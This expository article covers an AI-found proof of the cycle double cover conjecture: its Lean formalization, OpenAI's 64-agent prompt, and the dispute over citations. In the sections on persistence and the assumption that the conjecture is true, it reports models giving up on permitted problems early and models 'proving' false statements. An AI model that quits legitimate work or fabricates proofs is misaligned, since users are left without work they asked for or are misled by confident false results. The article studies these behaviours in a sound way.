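Using a true theorem as an axiom is safe only if its formal statement is correct. Fleischner's lemma, for example, guarantees a split that creates no bridge only if deleting the three chosen edges at the vertex v leaves the graph connected. Without this condition, the lemma is false. If a copy of K4 and a triangle share only the vertex v, and the three chosen edges are those of K4 at v, then splitting off any two leaves the third as the only connection between the two parts, so it becomes a bridge. A false axiom like this could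 be used to derive a contradiction in Lean, and from that a proof of any statement, including the conjecture.

### Is it the right theorem?

Lean cannot compare a formal statement with an English sentence. As Soltani Moakhar and colleagues explain, no automatic procedure can confirm that the two match, because the original statement is in ordinary language. A reader has to check the definitions, and several plausible mistakes would change the theorem:

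| Mistake in the definitions | Effect on the theorem | Could Lean accept a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| A cycle may go along an edge and straight back | It becomes trivial, even for graphs with bridges | yes |
| Two vertices may have at most one edge between them, and loops are excluded | It omits graphs with parallel edges or loops | yes |
| A bridge is any edge whose deletion leaves the graph disconnected | It omits disconnected graphs that have edges | yes |
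| The cover may not contain the same cycle twice | It becomes false, for example for a single triangle | no |
| A loop counts only once at its vertex | It becomes false, because a loop is no longer a cycle | no |

If a mistake makes the theorem false, nobody can finish the proof. A mistake that makes the theorem too weak is more dangerous because Lean can accept the proof without warning. In the first row, walking along every edge and back "covers" each edge twice, which is the failed proof from Zhang's exercise. A reader could notice this because the proof would never need the graph to be bridgeless.

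The second and third mistakes would leave gaps that are easy to fill. To extend the theorem from graphs without loops or parallel edges to all graphs, one can put two new vertices on every edge. A loop becomes a triangle, and parallel edges become separate paths. The new graph is still bridgeless, and erasing the new vertices turns its double cover into one of the original graph. For disconnected graphs, one can apply the theorem to each connected piece and combine the lists. The definition in the third row fails for disconnected graphs because they stay disconnected whichever edge one deletes. OpenAI's prompt avoids this by defining a bridge as an edge whose deletion increases the number of pieces.

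The proof requested in the prompt was for graphs without loops, while the theorem in OpenAI's paper is about every finite bridgeless graph. The paper allows parallel edges but doesn't discuss loops in general graphs, and cites Jaeger to move directly to loopless cubic graphs. Kintali spells out the details and, like Oum, covers each loop separately. Removing the loops cannot create a bridge, because a loop never connects two different vertices. He ignores vertices without edges and treats the connected pieces separately. If no edges remain after he removes the loops, he starts with an empty list of cycles.

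Theo has its own safeguards against formalizing a statement incorrectly. It removes the comments from the Lean code, since they might suggest what the code was meant to express, and then runs four checks using more than one model. In two checks, a model compares the code directly with the original statement, and in the other two, a model first translates the code back into English. Theo also tests new definitions by trying to prove well-known facts about them. For example, if a definition of "cycle" allowed walking along an edge and back, Theo should be unable to prove that a bridge lies on no cycle.

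These checks depend on the judgement of language models, so Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also had human experts compare the formal statements with the papers. This comparison is easier for the cycle double cover conjecture than for most research results, because the conjecture can be stated with only a few elementary definitions.

### Publication

OpenAI published the paper on its own website. In July, Hušek and Šámal noted that it had not yet appeared in a refereed publication, and in September Zhang still described the proof as recently announced. OpenAI has not announced that it has submitted the paper to a journal. Refereeing could still improve the paper's references and fill in the steps it leaves to the literature. It is very unlikely to uncover a mistake in the main argument, because the argument is less than two pages long, specialists have read it closely without finding a mistake,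 and it has been formalized in Lean several times.

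## How the 64 agents were organised

In an ultra run, one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol acts as the root agent. It receives the task, starts the subagents, gives each one work and combines their results. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes this arrangement and confirms that ChatGPT's ultra setting uses it. For the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI also gave the root agent detailed instructions for running the team.

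### The ultra setting

On its launch page, OpenAI contrasts ultra with "max", a setting that gives the model more time to explore alternatives and check its work. Ultra uses more tokens, the fragments of text by which OpenAI measures and charges for a model's work, to get better results sooner. The launch page compares it with a single agent on three tests, none of them mathematical:

| Test | One agent | Ultra, four agents |
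|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (software vulnerabilities) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a feature that developers can use to build something similar. An agent can start a subagent, send it a message, give it more work, wait for updates, interrupt it, or list all the agents and what they are doing. Subagents can also start subagents. All the agents use the same model and tools, but each has its own context, the text it is working from, so what one agent has tried doesn't appear in another's context unless an agent passes it on.

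Each agent reasons at length in its own context before it answers. According to the system card, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

At most 64 agents could work at the same time. Ethan Knight's announcement, as reprinted by King of Computer Media, mentions "64 subagents", but the prompt allowed "up to 64 concurrent agents". In the public developer feature, such a limit counts only the subagents active at one moment, and a run can create any number in total. If the same was true here, the root agent could have kept replacing finished subagents, and the total may be well above 64. The details may differ, since the prompt refers to "multiagent v2" and the public feature is labelled version 1.

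### Rules for dividing up the search

After stating the problem, OpenAI's prompt gives nine rules for managing the search. It forbids fixed assignments such as "N agents for strategy X" and tells the root agent to start with varied approaches. It names eleven kinds of approach, including structural inductions, embeddings, extremal arguments and computational checks. The eventual proof uses two others on the list, "flow formulations" and "algebraic viewpoints", but the prompt doesn't mention three-bit strings, pair labels or any other specific part of the proof.

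The root agent must not tell most of the other agents which approach it currently favours, so that they don't all converge on "the same attractive but incomplete reduction". It should keep several incompatible routes going for multiple rounds, and let agents exchange ideas only after each route is developed enough for its strengths and gaps to be clear.

The root agent keeps a register of approaches to check whether the search is still varied. It groups them by mathematical idea rather than wording, because the same idea can be described in very different terms. For example, finding a strong embedding of a cubic graph is equivalent to finding a cycle double cover, so an agent that glues discs together and an agent that lists cycles may be stuck on the same problem. If too many agents end up in one group, the root agent should move some of them to neglected approaches.

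The conjecture is easy to reduce to a statement that is just as hard, such as the claim that every snark has a double cover. The prompt tells the root agent to treat such a route as blocked, and to assign more agents to it only if an agent proposes a new mechanism, invariant or construction. Agents must also return concrete lemmas, equations or counterexamples. The root agent should reject status reports and any claim that an unproved "global compatibility statement" is "routine".

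The finished proof depends on a compatibility statement of this kind, that the two ends of every edge can be made to agree. An agent that stopped there would only have restated the problem. The parity identity is the sort of new mechanism that justifies reopening a blocked route. It isn't known whether the search went through these stages.

Other projects have run into the problems these rules are meant to prevent. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes one agent that directed 141 subagents across twelve university competition problems, using a proof checker called Rocq. More than 80 subagents worked on each of the two hardest problems, and many of them attacked the same difficulty without a fundamentally new idea.

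In their work on *Stellar Colosseum*, a Google Research system for long proofs, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) found that a rare but promising direction can disappear when many agents propose variants of one idea. They suggest grouping strategies by their central mechanism and developing each group separately, which is similar to the register in OpenAI's prompt. Their early trials were encouraging but not systematic.

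### The adversarial agents

The prompt also requires adversarial agents, whose job is to find mistakes in every candidate proof. It lists seven things to check:

- whether the cover contains every edge exactly twice
- closed routes that repeat an edge and so are not cycles
- pairs of parallel edges, which do count as cycles
- disconnected graphs
- cutvertices, whose removal disconnects part of the graph
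- bridges that a reduction creates
- circular arguments that assume a statement equivalent to the conjecture

A graph with six vertices shows how a faulty proof could create a bridge and then overlook it by counting something as a cycle that isn't one. The graph consists of the triangles 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, joined by the edges 2–5 and 3–4, and has no bridge. A proof by induction might delete 2–5, take a double cover of the smaller graph, and then try to put the edge back. But without 2–5, the edge 3–4 is a bridge, so the smaller graph has no double cover.

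A careless proof might still appear to give a cycle double cover. The closed route 1-2-3-4-5-6-4-3-1 uses every edge of the two triangles once and the bridge 3–4 twice. Together, this route and the two triangles use every edge exactly twice. They would pass a check that only counted edges, but the route is not a cycle because it uses the bridge in both directions.

OpenAI's final proof avoids both mistakes, because each of its strings traces only genuine cycles and the reduction to cubic graphs creates no bridges.

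Lin and colleagues use similar agents, which they call falsifiers, and attach each objection to the proposal it concerns so that later agents see both. They warn that a proof may still be wrong even if a falsifier finds no errors in it. The same applies to OpenAI's audit, in which copies of one model check each other and may miss the same errors. The Lean formalizations are much stronger evidence that the proof is correct.

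### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The prompt shows only what OpenAI asked the agents to do. OpenAI has not published the logs of the run, so outsiders can't tell which agent found the key step, how many rounds there were, or whether the adversarial agents rejected any earlier proofs. One subagent may have found the whole argument on its own in the first round, in which case most of the coordination made no difference.

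The run took just under an hour, so the 64 agents could have done up to 64 hours of work in total. OpenAI has not said how many tokens the run used or what it cost. If each agent wrote 100 tokens a second for a full hour, their combined output would cost about $690 at the launch price of $30 per million output tokens. That speed is only an assumption to give a sense of scale, and the estimate excludes the text the agents read.

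It is also unknown how many earlier runs failed, and whether OpenAI tried the same prompt on other problems. The prompt's wording suggests that it did. The problem appears under the heading "Current task statement", and the prompt later refers to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", which would be odd if it had been written for one conjecture. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester quoted by The Decoder, noted that AI companies attack many open problems at once and report only the successes. The proof shows that this method can work, but its success rate can't be estimated without the number of failures.

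OpenAI disclosed different information about the later results it published in August 2026. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents what it calls a selection of results from an internal version of OpenAI's next major model, Astra. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, reports that OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000 and released the model's own reconstructions of how it found the proofs. OpenAI did not release the prompts or say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

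In October, OpenAI published 372 more results from an unreleased model. This time the number of problems attempted is known, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts it at about 4,000. Roughly one in eleven led to a published result, and not all of those were full solutions. The paper very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results.

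Almost all of these results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to OpenAI's statement in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Solving open problems therefore doesn't always require a large team of agents. The later model may have been stronger, though, so GPT-5.6 Sol may still have needed a large team in July.

### Attempts to reproduce the result

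Nobody appears to have published an attempt to find the cycle double cover proof again, either with one agent or with another company's model. The prompt is public, so others could try. But a newer model may have been trained on the proof, and any model with web access could look it up. The most informative test would be to run GPT-5.6 Sol without web access, many times with one agent and many times with 64, using the same total number of tokens.

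People have tried this kind of test on other OpenAI results. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said the public model Claude Fable reproduced about half of the ten August results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, which reports his claim, says it still needs a like-for-like public comparison.

Lin and colleagues ran their system on Erdős's unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model had already disproved Erdős's conjecture about it. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the system produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration. The draft had the same central structure as OpenAI's solution, so another company's model, working as a team, could find at least one of OpenAI's approaches.

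### Many agents or one long run

Suppose an agent has a probability q of solving a problem in each hour of work, independent of the other hours. The probability of success in B hours of work is 1 − (1 − q)^B, however the hours are divided among agents. With q = 1%, 64 hours of work give a 47% chance of success. One agent working for 64 hours would be as likely to succeed as 64 agents working separately for one hour each, but the 64 agents would finish much sooner.

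Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, tested when this simple model is accurate. They gave four language models 57 olympiad problems, with 1.6 million tokens per problem split among one, two, four or eight independent attempts. They also ran attempts that started with a solution sketch of at most 25 words, to separate finding an idea from writing out the proof.

Given the sketch, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 attempts within the first 200,000 tokens and only six more with eight times as many tokens. It mainly had difficulty finding the idea, and the simple formula predicted its results well. Claude Opus 4.8 often needed longer to write out the proof, which favours long attempts. The main argument of the cycle double cover proof takes less than two pages, so it was probably also hard to find but quick to write, and dividing the work among many agents should have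 had little disadvantage. However, Olympiad problems are much easier than famous conjectures, and the agents in this study worked alone.

Organized teams have done much better than single agents on research mathematics, though usually with more computing power. Lin and colleagues tested models on 300 theorems from leading computer science conferences, using an automated grader that had access to the published proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of the theorems when asked directly and 54.0% within their system, which generates many candidate strategies and criticizes each one. GPT-5.6 Pro proved 68.0% when asked directly, so a better model helped more than better organization. *Maestro* (2026) tested agents on formally proving 89 theorems from recent preprints. A plain coding agent proved 33 on average across four models, and a coordinated team proved 54.

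Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, made a fairer comparison by giving lone agents and teams the same total number of agents and the same working time. On each of 12 automatically scored tasks, they ran 100 agents for 12 hours, first working alone and then in ten teams of ten whose members shared a forum, and compared the best result from each setup. All the agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. The teams won on 10 tasks. The largest difference was in formalizing Carleson's theorem, a famously difficult result about Fourier series, where the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

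Wang and colleagues compared a single team of 100 agents with ten teams of ten on four tasks, and the single team did 8% to 30% worse on all four. Team members copy each other's best solutions, which helps a small team but can make a large one settle on a single approach too early. This result supports OpenAI's rule that most agents should not know which approach is favoured.

Wang and colleagues also found that a manager can make a team perform worse. On three tasks, they replaced the forum with one agent that assigned all the work and collected all the reports. These teams did worse than both the forum teams and the lone agents, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. OpenAI's root agent has a similar role, so it could also have slowed the search. But OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 to coordinate several agents, and Wang and colleagues used a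 much smaller model.

The closest measurements for GPT-5.6 Sol itself come from programming. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on building whole software repositories. On one repository, a GPT-5.6 Sol team scored 8.7 points more than a single agent at equal cost. On another, a team using the newer GPT-6.1 Sol led a single agent by 85.4 to 73.0 after four hours, but at equal cost the single agent scored 6.7 points more.

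## The instructions to persist and what they explain

The prompt also contains four instructions about how long and how hard the model should try, each of which rules out a different way of avoiding the problem. The prompt contains no praise and doesn't mention the model's abilities, though the press described these instructions as encouragement. According to Scientific American, "all it took was telling the artificial intelligence not to give up", and the article's subheading gave the secret as "Tell it to believe in itself".

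### What the four instructions block

| Instruction | Words from the prompt | Behaviour it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that a proof exists | "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists" | Looking for a counterexample, or deciding that the problem is out of reach |
| Return nothing partial | "Do not return a reduction, partial result, isolated missing lemma" | Handing in something easier than the conjecture |
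| Keep working | "Spend at least 8 hours on this before even thinking of returning" | Stopping when the first approaches fail |
| Don't look up the problem's status | "do not answer that it is open" | Reporting on the literature instead of doing mathematics |

The instruction against partial results is the most detailed. OpenAI lists what doesn't count, including proofs for special classes of graphs, reductions to another unproved conjecture and computer checks up to a fixed size. Most of the human work on the conjecture before 2026 is of these kinds, so a model that imitated the literature would have produced more partial results.

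The prompt contradicts itself on this point. Under one rule, the root agent must report "the strongest rigorously proved derivation and its exact remaining gap" if no proof survives the audit, but the closing instructions forbid this. Since the run succeeded, we don't know which rule the model would have followed. If it had followed the closing instructions, it could only have given an answer that looked like a complete proof.

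The model was still allowed to search the web for "ordinary mathematical background or standard named theorems", which would include the eight-flow theorem. It was not allowed to look for a solution to the conjecture or check whether the conjecture was open. The prompt doesn't specify whether a survey of partial results counts as background. Without the run's logs, outsiders can't tell what the model looked up, if anything.

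### Models that stop early

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of the prompt is "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". The rules for directing the agents make up nearly half of it and the four instructions above about a quarter, so he is right if "scaffolding" covers both. According to the article, many mathematicians have found that models try to avoid looking for new proofs by pointing to failed human attempts.

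Two other sources give evidence of this habit. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (June 2026) reports that a basic language model given an unsolved problem will either call it too hard or make up a solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026), a model attempted an open problem, acknowledged the gaps in its reasoning and did not claim a proof. The expert who assessed the attempt thought this was appropriate, and for most users it would be. OpenAI's instructions suppress this usually desirable habit, which only makes sense if someone checks the result carefully.

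The best measurements of what happens when models have to keep going come from Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*. They tested seven models on 50 research problems, 40 of which had solutions from 2026, while the other 10 were still open. The agents had three hours per problem and had to submit their proofs in Lean. In one version of the test, a session ended when the agent stopped. In the other, a program kept resuming the session, with a message that gave the remaining time and suggested concrete things to try. These are the results without web access, out of the 40 solved problems:

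| Model | Median time before stopping | Solved if the agent could stop | Solved if resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 minutes | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 1.7 minutes | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.1 minutes | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 30 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90 minutes | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 180 minutes | 0 | 0 |

The three models that usually stopped within minutes together went from 2 solutions to 13. The other four, which worked for longer, went from 7 to 6. So it seems that telling a model to persist helps mainly if it would otherwise have stopped early. The agents were told from the start that they had three hours, but that was not enough to make them use the time.

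Yao and colleagues also removed lines that revealed whether a problem was open. They did this in every run, so the experiment doesn't measure how much it helped. Some agents still gave up within seconds.

Persistence also had limits. Without live web access, three of the less important problems, which people had solved with short constructions, accounted for 44 of the 53 successes, and no agent solved any of the 10 open problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 often stalled even when the program resumed it, repeating that no progress was possible. Each model had only one attempt per problem in each version, so the smaller differences in the table could be luck.

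The amount of work a model does may matter more than the wording of the instructions to do it. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) had agents work on 492 conjectures about integer sequences until they found a proof or disproof or reached a limit, usually on spending. The share of conjectures they resolved rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, a more elaborate agent with subagents, memory and a longer system prompt did no better than the simpler agent.

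### Did the instructions produce the proof?

OpenAI hasn't published a run without these instructions, so there is nothing to compare the successful run with. Finding out what each instruction contributed would require removing them one at a time and running each version of the prompt repeatedly.

The model didn't follow the demand for eight hours, since it returned its proof in just under an hour. The demand may still have kept it working that long. By comparison, GPT-6.1-sol, a later OpenAI model, typically stopped after about three minutes in tests by Yao and colleagues. But the prompt also told the root agent to keep launching new rounds, and that rule alone might have been enough. Thomas Bloom's view, reported by The Decoder, that the AI found the key step by patiently trying small variations would fit either explanation.

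Models can also solve open problems without this kind of pressure. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* calls the prompt "a straightforward query to a chatbot".

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that was nearly the opposite of OpenAI's. They gave 200 conjectures, chosen at random from recent papers, to GPT-5.6 Sol. They told it not to assume that the conjectures were true, that "UNRESOLVED is an acceptable outcome" and that a proof with a gap was far worse. The model still returned 33 proofs and 49 counterexamples. Between 80% and 85% of these passed a check by another instance of the same model, which is weaker evidence than a check by experts or Lean. Most of these conjectures have probably had far less attention than the cycle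 double cover conjecture, so they may need less persistence.

Jenne and colleagues then gave the 118 unresolved conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, with instructions more like OpenAI's. These included "Do not stop because the problem is labeled open" and a ban on web search. The model produced another 11 proofs and 15 counterexamples. It isn't clear how much the new instructions contributed, since the second model was also stronger and could build on the first model's notes.

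They banned web search because some of the first answers read more like literature reviews than attempts to solve the problem. The model had made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture. Nine of the proofs were for conjectures that a later paper had already settled, and only three of those nine proofs contained an independent argument. This supports OpenAI's decision to restrict searching to keep the model working on the mathematics and to ensure that any proof was its own.

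### The assumption that the conjecture is true

The instruction to assume that a proof exists differs from the other three because it also gives the model information. It means all 64 agents can work on a proof, when it would otherwise make sense for some to look for a counterexample.

Telling an agent to assume that a conjecture is true would be risky for a typical conjecture. Across their three rounds, Jenne and colleagues got 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Many of the counterexamples exploited a missing condition instead of refuting the intended claim, so these numbers probably overstate how often conjectures are really false. But some conjectures fail in ways that nobody would notice without looking. In Adamczewski's experiment, a run that cost $56 disproved a 2013 conjecture by Zhi-Wei Sun with a counterexample at n = 550,172. An agent that had to assume the conjecture was true could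 not have returned that answer. The same instruction would have misdirected an agent working on the unit-distance conjecture, which was also false.

The hint probably helped less with the cycle double cover conjecture. Huck's bound means that any counterexample would have at least 126 vertices, and one would also have to prove that no list of cycles in it is a double cover. For a model with this information, these difficulties would have been a good reason to work mostly on a proof even without the hint.

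A model that assumes a statement is true can also "prove" it when it is false. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to make them false but still plausible, and asked models to prove them. GPT-5 "proved" the false statements least often, 28.5% of the time. On problems that required a proof, its rate was 20.8% if it could solve the original problem and 47.2% if it couldn't. This suggests that the risk is higher for famous open conjectures, which are much harder, although GPT-5.6 Sol is much newer and may be less prone to this mistake.

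The direction of the request seems to matter more than what the model can work out. When Petrov and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-4B to disprove the false statements, it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. When they presented the same statements as true, it "proved" 55.5% of them. They tried several ways of reducing this number:

| Method | False statements "proved" by Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
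| Plain request | 55.5% |
| Telling it to check the statement first | 43.7% |
| Having it check and revise its own work repeatedly | 43.1% |
| Repeated checking with a warning that the statement may be false | 32.1% |

OpenAI's prompt has adversarial agents check the work repeatedly, but it does not allow the answer that the statement is false, so it lacks one of the two protections that worked best together.

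People can also mistake wrong answers for right ones. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on their own unpublished results. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company initially thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. In the second round of First Proof, wrong answers sometimes cost almost $1,000 in model fees, according to Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, in Scientific American.

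Wrong answers also take time to check. When Yao and colleagues made GPT-6.1-sol continue, the number of attempts that left a Lean file rose from 25 to all 50, but it solved only seven problems. Lean can reject the failures automatically, but a mathematician would have to read failed proofs in English. Telling a model to persist is much more practical when checking takes little effort, as it did for the short proof of the cycle double cover conjecture.

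### What the authors of the prompt contributed

OpenAI credits the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and Oum also describes it as "due to GPT 5.6". Adamczewski points out that outsiders cannot judge such claims for many AI results in mathematics, because the prompts are unpublished and may contain human insight. The prompt for this proof is public and contains no lemma or construction from the proof.

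The prompt states the problem carefully. When Jenne and colleagues gave models conjectures taken from papers, the models sometimes "refuted" them with trivial objects, such as a graph with a single vertex, that the original authors had probably never meant to include. A careless version of the cycle double cover conjecture would also have trivial counterexamples, for example if it didn't allow repeated cycles. OpenAI avoided this with exact definitions, which also cover parallel edges, disconnected graphs and graphs without edges.

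The most specialised part of the prompt is the list of mistakes for the adversarial agents to look for. Whoever wrote it knew how proofs of this conjecture tend to go wrong. The list can help a model reject a bad proof, but it doesn't include a method for finding a good one. OpenAI hasn't said who wrote the prompt or whether a model helped draft it, so even this part may not be entirely human work.

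People sometimes intervene after writing the first prompt. OpenAI disclosed that its staff interacted manually with the models during its First Proof attempts in February. Willison quotes a prompt from Anthropic's search for cryptographic weaknesses that includes the words "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that someone had already said this. OpenAI published what it calls the full prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture and mentions no human intervention during the run.

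A doctoral adviser who gave a student a problem, exact definitions and a list of common mistakes would normally be thanked in the paper but not named as an author. By that standard, it is fair to credit the model with finding the argument. But people chose the conjecture and bet that it was true. If it had been false, the prompt would have kept 64 agents looking for a proof that didn't exist.

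## What the proof owes to earlier work and the dispute over citations

Mathematicians outside OpenAI also have a claim to some of the credit. Thomas Bloom admired the proof but objected that the paper leaves out work it builds on. His argument, as The Decoder reports it, has four premises:

- The strategy goes back at least to a 1983 paper by Jean-Claude Bermond, Bill Jackson and François Jaeger.
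- OpenAI's paper does not mention that work.
- Anyone who reads only the paper might think that the AI invented the strategy.
- The model probably drew on such work, because its "first problem-solving instinct is generally to search for all related papers".

Bloom added that this is a frequent problem with AI-generated proofs.

### The ten references

Bloom is right that OpenAI doesn't cite the 1983 paper. Of the ten works it does cite, four concern who posed the conjecture and four concern flows. The other two are Jaeger's 1985 survey and the theorem of Alspach, Goddyn and Zhang on graphs without a Petersen subdivision.

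The omission is limited to earlier work, some of it by Jaeger, on building cycle covers from the flows that the eight-flow theorem provides. OpenAI credits the theorem itself to Kilpatrick's thesis and a 1976 paper by Jaeger, so readers won't think the model invented the flow.

OpenAI also leaves out a paper in which Tutte found double covers for 3-edge-colourable cubic graphs, though it cites the private letter of 1987 in which he names that paper. Zhang had told Fleischner that he would cite the letter in his next book, which came out in 2012, so OpenAI's reference may well come from there. The reference list covers the history of the problem quite well but is rather weak on the history of the method.

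### Covering every edge four times

Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger (1983), in *Shortest coverings of graphs with cycles*, studied the minimum total length of a list of cycles that contains every edge at least once. They showed that this minimum is at most 5/3 of the number of edges, a bound that Noga Alon and Michael Tarsi also proved. The 1983 paper also uses the eight-flow theorem to find seven even subgraphs that together contain every edge exactly four times.

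Oum proves the second result in a few lines. The three bits of a nowhere-zero F₂³-flow f define three even subgraphs, C₁, C₂ and C₃. Taking the symmetric difference (△) of two or all three of them gives four more. Each of these seven subgraphs corresponds to a nonzero three-bit string h that shows which of C₁, C₂ and C₃ were used, so 110 stands for C₁ △ C₂. An edge e belongs to the subgraph for h exactly when the dot product h·f(e) is 1.

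We now count the strings h for which h·f(e) = 1. Since f(e) is not 000, it has a 1 in some position. Changing the bit of h in that position changes the dot product, so the eight possible strings form four pairs, and exactly one string in each pair has dot product 1 with f(e). None of these four strings is 000, so every edge belongs to exactly four of the seven subgraphs.

For K4, with the flow that came from three spanning trees, the seven subgraphs are:

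| String h | Combination | Subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | C₁ | triangle 234 |
| 010 | C₂ | triangle 134 |
| 001 | C₃ | triangle 124 |
| 111 | C₁ △ C₂ △ C₃ | triangle 123 |
| 110 | C₁ △ C₂ | 1-3-2-4-1 |
| 101 | C₁ △ C₃ | 1-2-3-4-1 |
| 011 | C₂ △ C₃ | 1-2-4-3-1 |

The four triangles form one double cover of K4, and the three 4-cycles form another. If the seven subgraphs always split into two double covers like this, the 1983 theorem would have settled the conjecture.

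No selection of the seven subgraphs from a nowhere-zero F₂³-flow on a snark contains every edge exactly twice, even if subgraphs are repeated. Every such flow uses all seven nonzero labels, and each subgraph contains the edges of exactly four labels. If k subgraphs contained every edge exactly twice, counting labels would give 4k = 2 × 7 = 14, which no whole number k satisfies.

In 1992 Genghua Fan used Seymour's 6-flow theorem to find ten even subgraphs that together contain every edge exactly six times. Combining copies of these with copies of a list that covers every edge exactly four times gives a cover for every even number from four up, so only the double cover remained open.

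### What the 2026 proof adds

The two arguments start in the same place and then separate:

| Step | 1983 | 2026 | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A nowhere-zero F₂³-flow | A nowhere-zero F₂³-flow | yes |
| Type of graph | Any bridgeless graph | Cubic graphs, after a standard reduction | partly |
| Plan | Build even subgraphs named by three-bit strings | Build even subgraphs named by three-bit strings | yes |
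| Edges in a subgraph | Those whose flow value has dot product 1 with its name | Those whose pair label contains its name | no |
| What determines them | The flow | The flow and the vertex shifts | no |
| Main difficulty | None once the flow exists | Making the two ends of every edge agree | no |
| Times each edge occurs | Four | Two | no |

In the 1983 construction, two edges with the same flow value always belong to the same subgraphs, but in OpenAI's they may belong to different ones, because four pairs have the same sum and the vertex shifts determine which pair an edge gets. The counting argument for snarks therefore doesn't apply to OpenAI's construction, but the labels must be made to agree, which is done using the compatibility equations and the parity identity.

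The 2026 cover determines the 1983 subgraphs. If an edge e has the pair {s, s′}, its flow value f(e) is s + s′, so h·f(e) = h·s + h·s′. This is 1 exactly when one of the names s and s′ has dot product 1 with h and the other has dot product 0. The 1983 subgraph for h is therefore the symmetric difference of the four new subgraphs whose names have dot product 1 with h. Constructing the 2026 cover from the 1983 subgraphs requires solving the compatibility equations.

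Bloom is right about the overall plan, which was at least 43 years old. The model began with the same flow and the same kind of target as the 1983 construction. But the plan alone gives covers that use each edge four times instead of twice. The steps that reduce four to two are not in the 1983 construction, and they make up most of OpenAI's argument.

### Tutte's version with two bits

Hušek and Šámal trace the technique back much further, to the paper that Tutte names in his letter. (Tutte dates it to 1948, while they and Zhang date it to 1949.) According to Zhang, Tutte proved there that a cubic graph is 3-edge-colourable exactly when it has a double cover by four even subgraphs that can be directed so that the two on each edge run in opposite directions. Tutte also proved that three such subgraphs are enough exactly when the graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices can be split into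 two groups with every edge joining one group to the other.

Hušek and Šámal show how Tutte's correspondence between colourings and double covers fits into OpenAI's equations. If the order of the edges at every vertex follows the colours, every right-hand side d_e is zero, so the system has an obvious solution. They call adding a right-hand side the "key novelty" of OpenAI's approach. It is needed for snarks, which have no 3-edge-colouring. If every d_e were zero in the symmetric version of the equations, neighbouring vertices would have the same three flow values, which would give such a colouring.

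Geelen divides the credit more simply, between Jaeger for the flow and OpenAI for the linear algebra that turns it into a double cover. Neither he nor Hušek and Šámal name the 1983 paper as the source of the strategy. Oum cites it only in a closing section on related conjectures, for the theorem about covering edges four times. This doesn't contradict Bloom, who allowed for older origins, but it suggests that specialists can reasonably disagree about which earlier paper deserves the most credit.

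### What a reader would conclude

OpenAI calls the step from flow values to pair labels "the key reduction" in its introduction, and attributes the whole proof to the model in its statement on AI use. A newcomer could easily conclude that nobody had used three-bit flows to build cycle covers before. OpenAI does describe the pair labels as a relaxed form of 3-edge-colouring and credits Szekeres with the double covers that such colourings give. This acknowledges some of the earlier human work behind the method, but not the work Bloom had in mind.

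Some journalists avoided the mistake. Scientific American described the proof as combining methods that people had tried before. Adam Spencer called the machine the "sole author" but dated the idea of using eight colours to the 1970s. These articles don't show that Bloom was wrong, because he was worried about people who read only OpenAI's paper. Spencer's reading list includes both Bloom's comments and the 1983 paper, and Scientific American interviewed mathematicians.

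One possible defence is that mathematicians don't normally trace every idea to its origin. *The Leiden Declaration*, a blog post about a set of proposed rules for AI in mathematics, describes citations as "only first-order", meaning that a mathematician cites the results a proof directly uses, but not the results behind them. OpenAI's proof uses and cites the eight-flow theorem, but it doesn't use the theorem about covering every edge four times.

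In this case the defence is weak.

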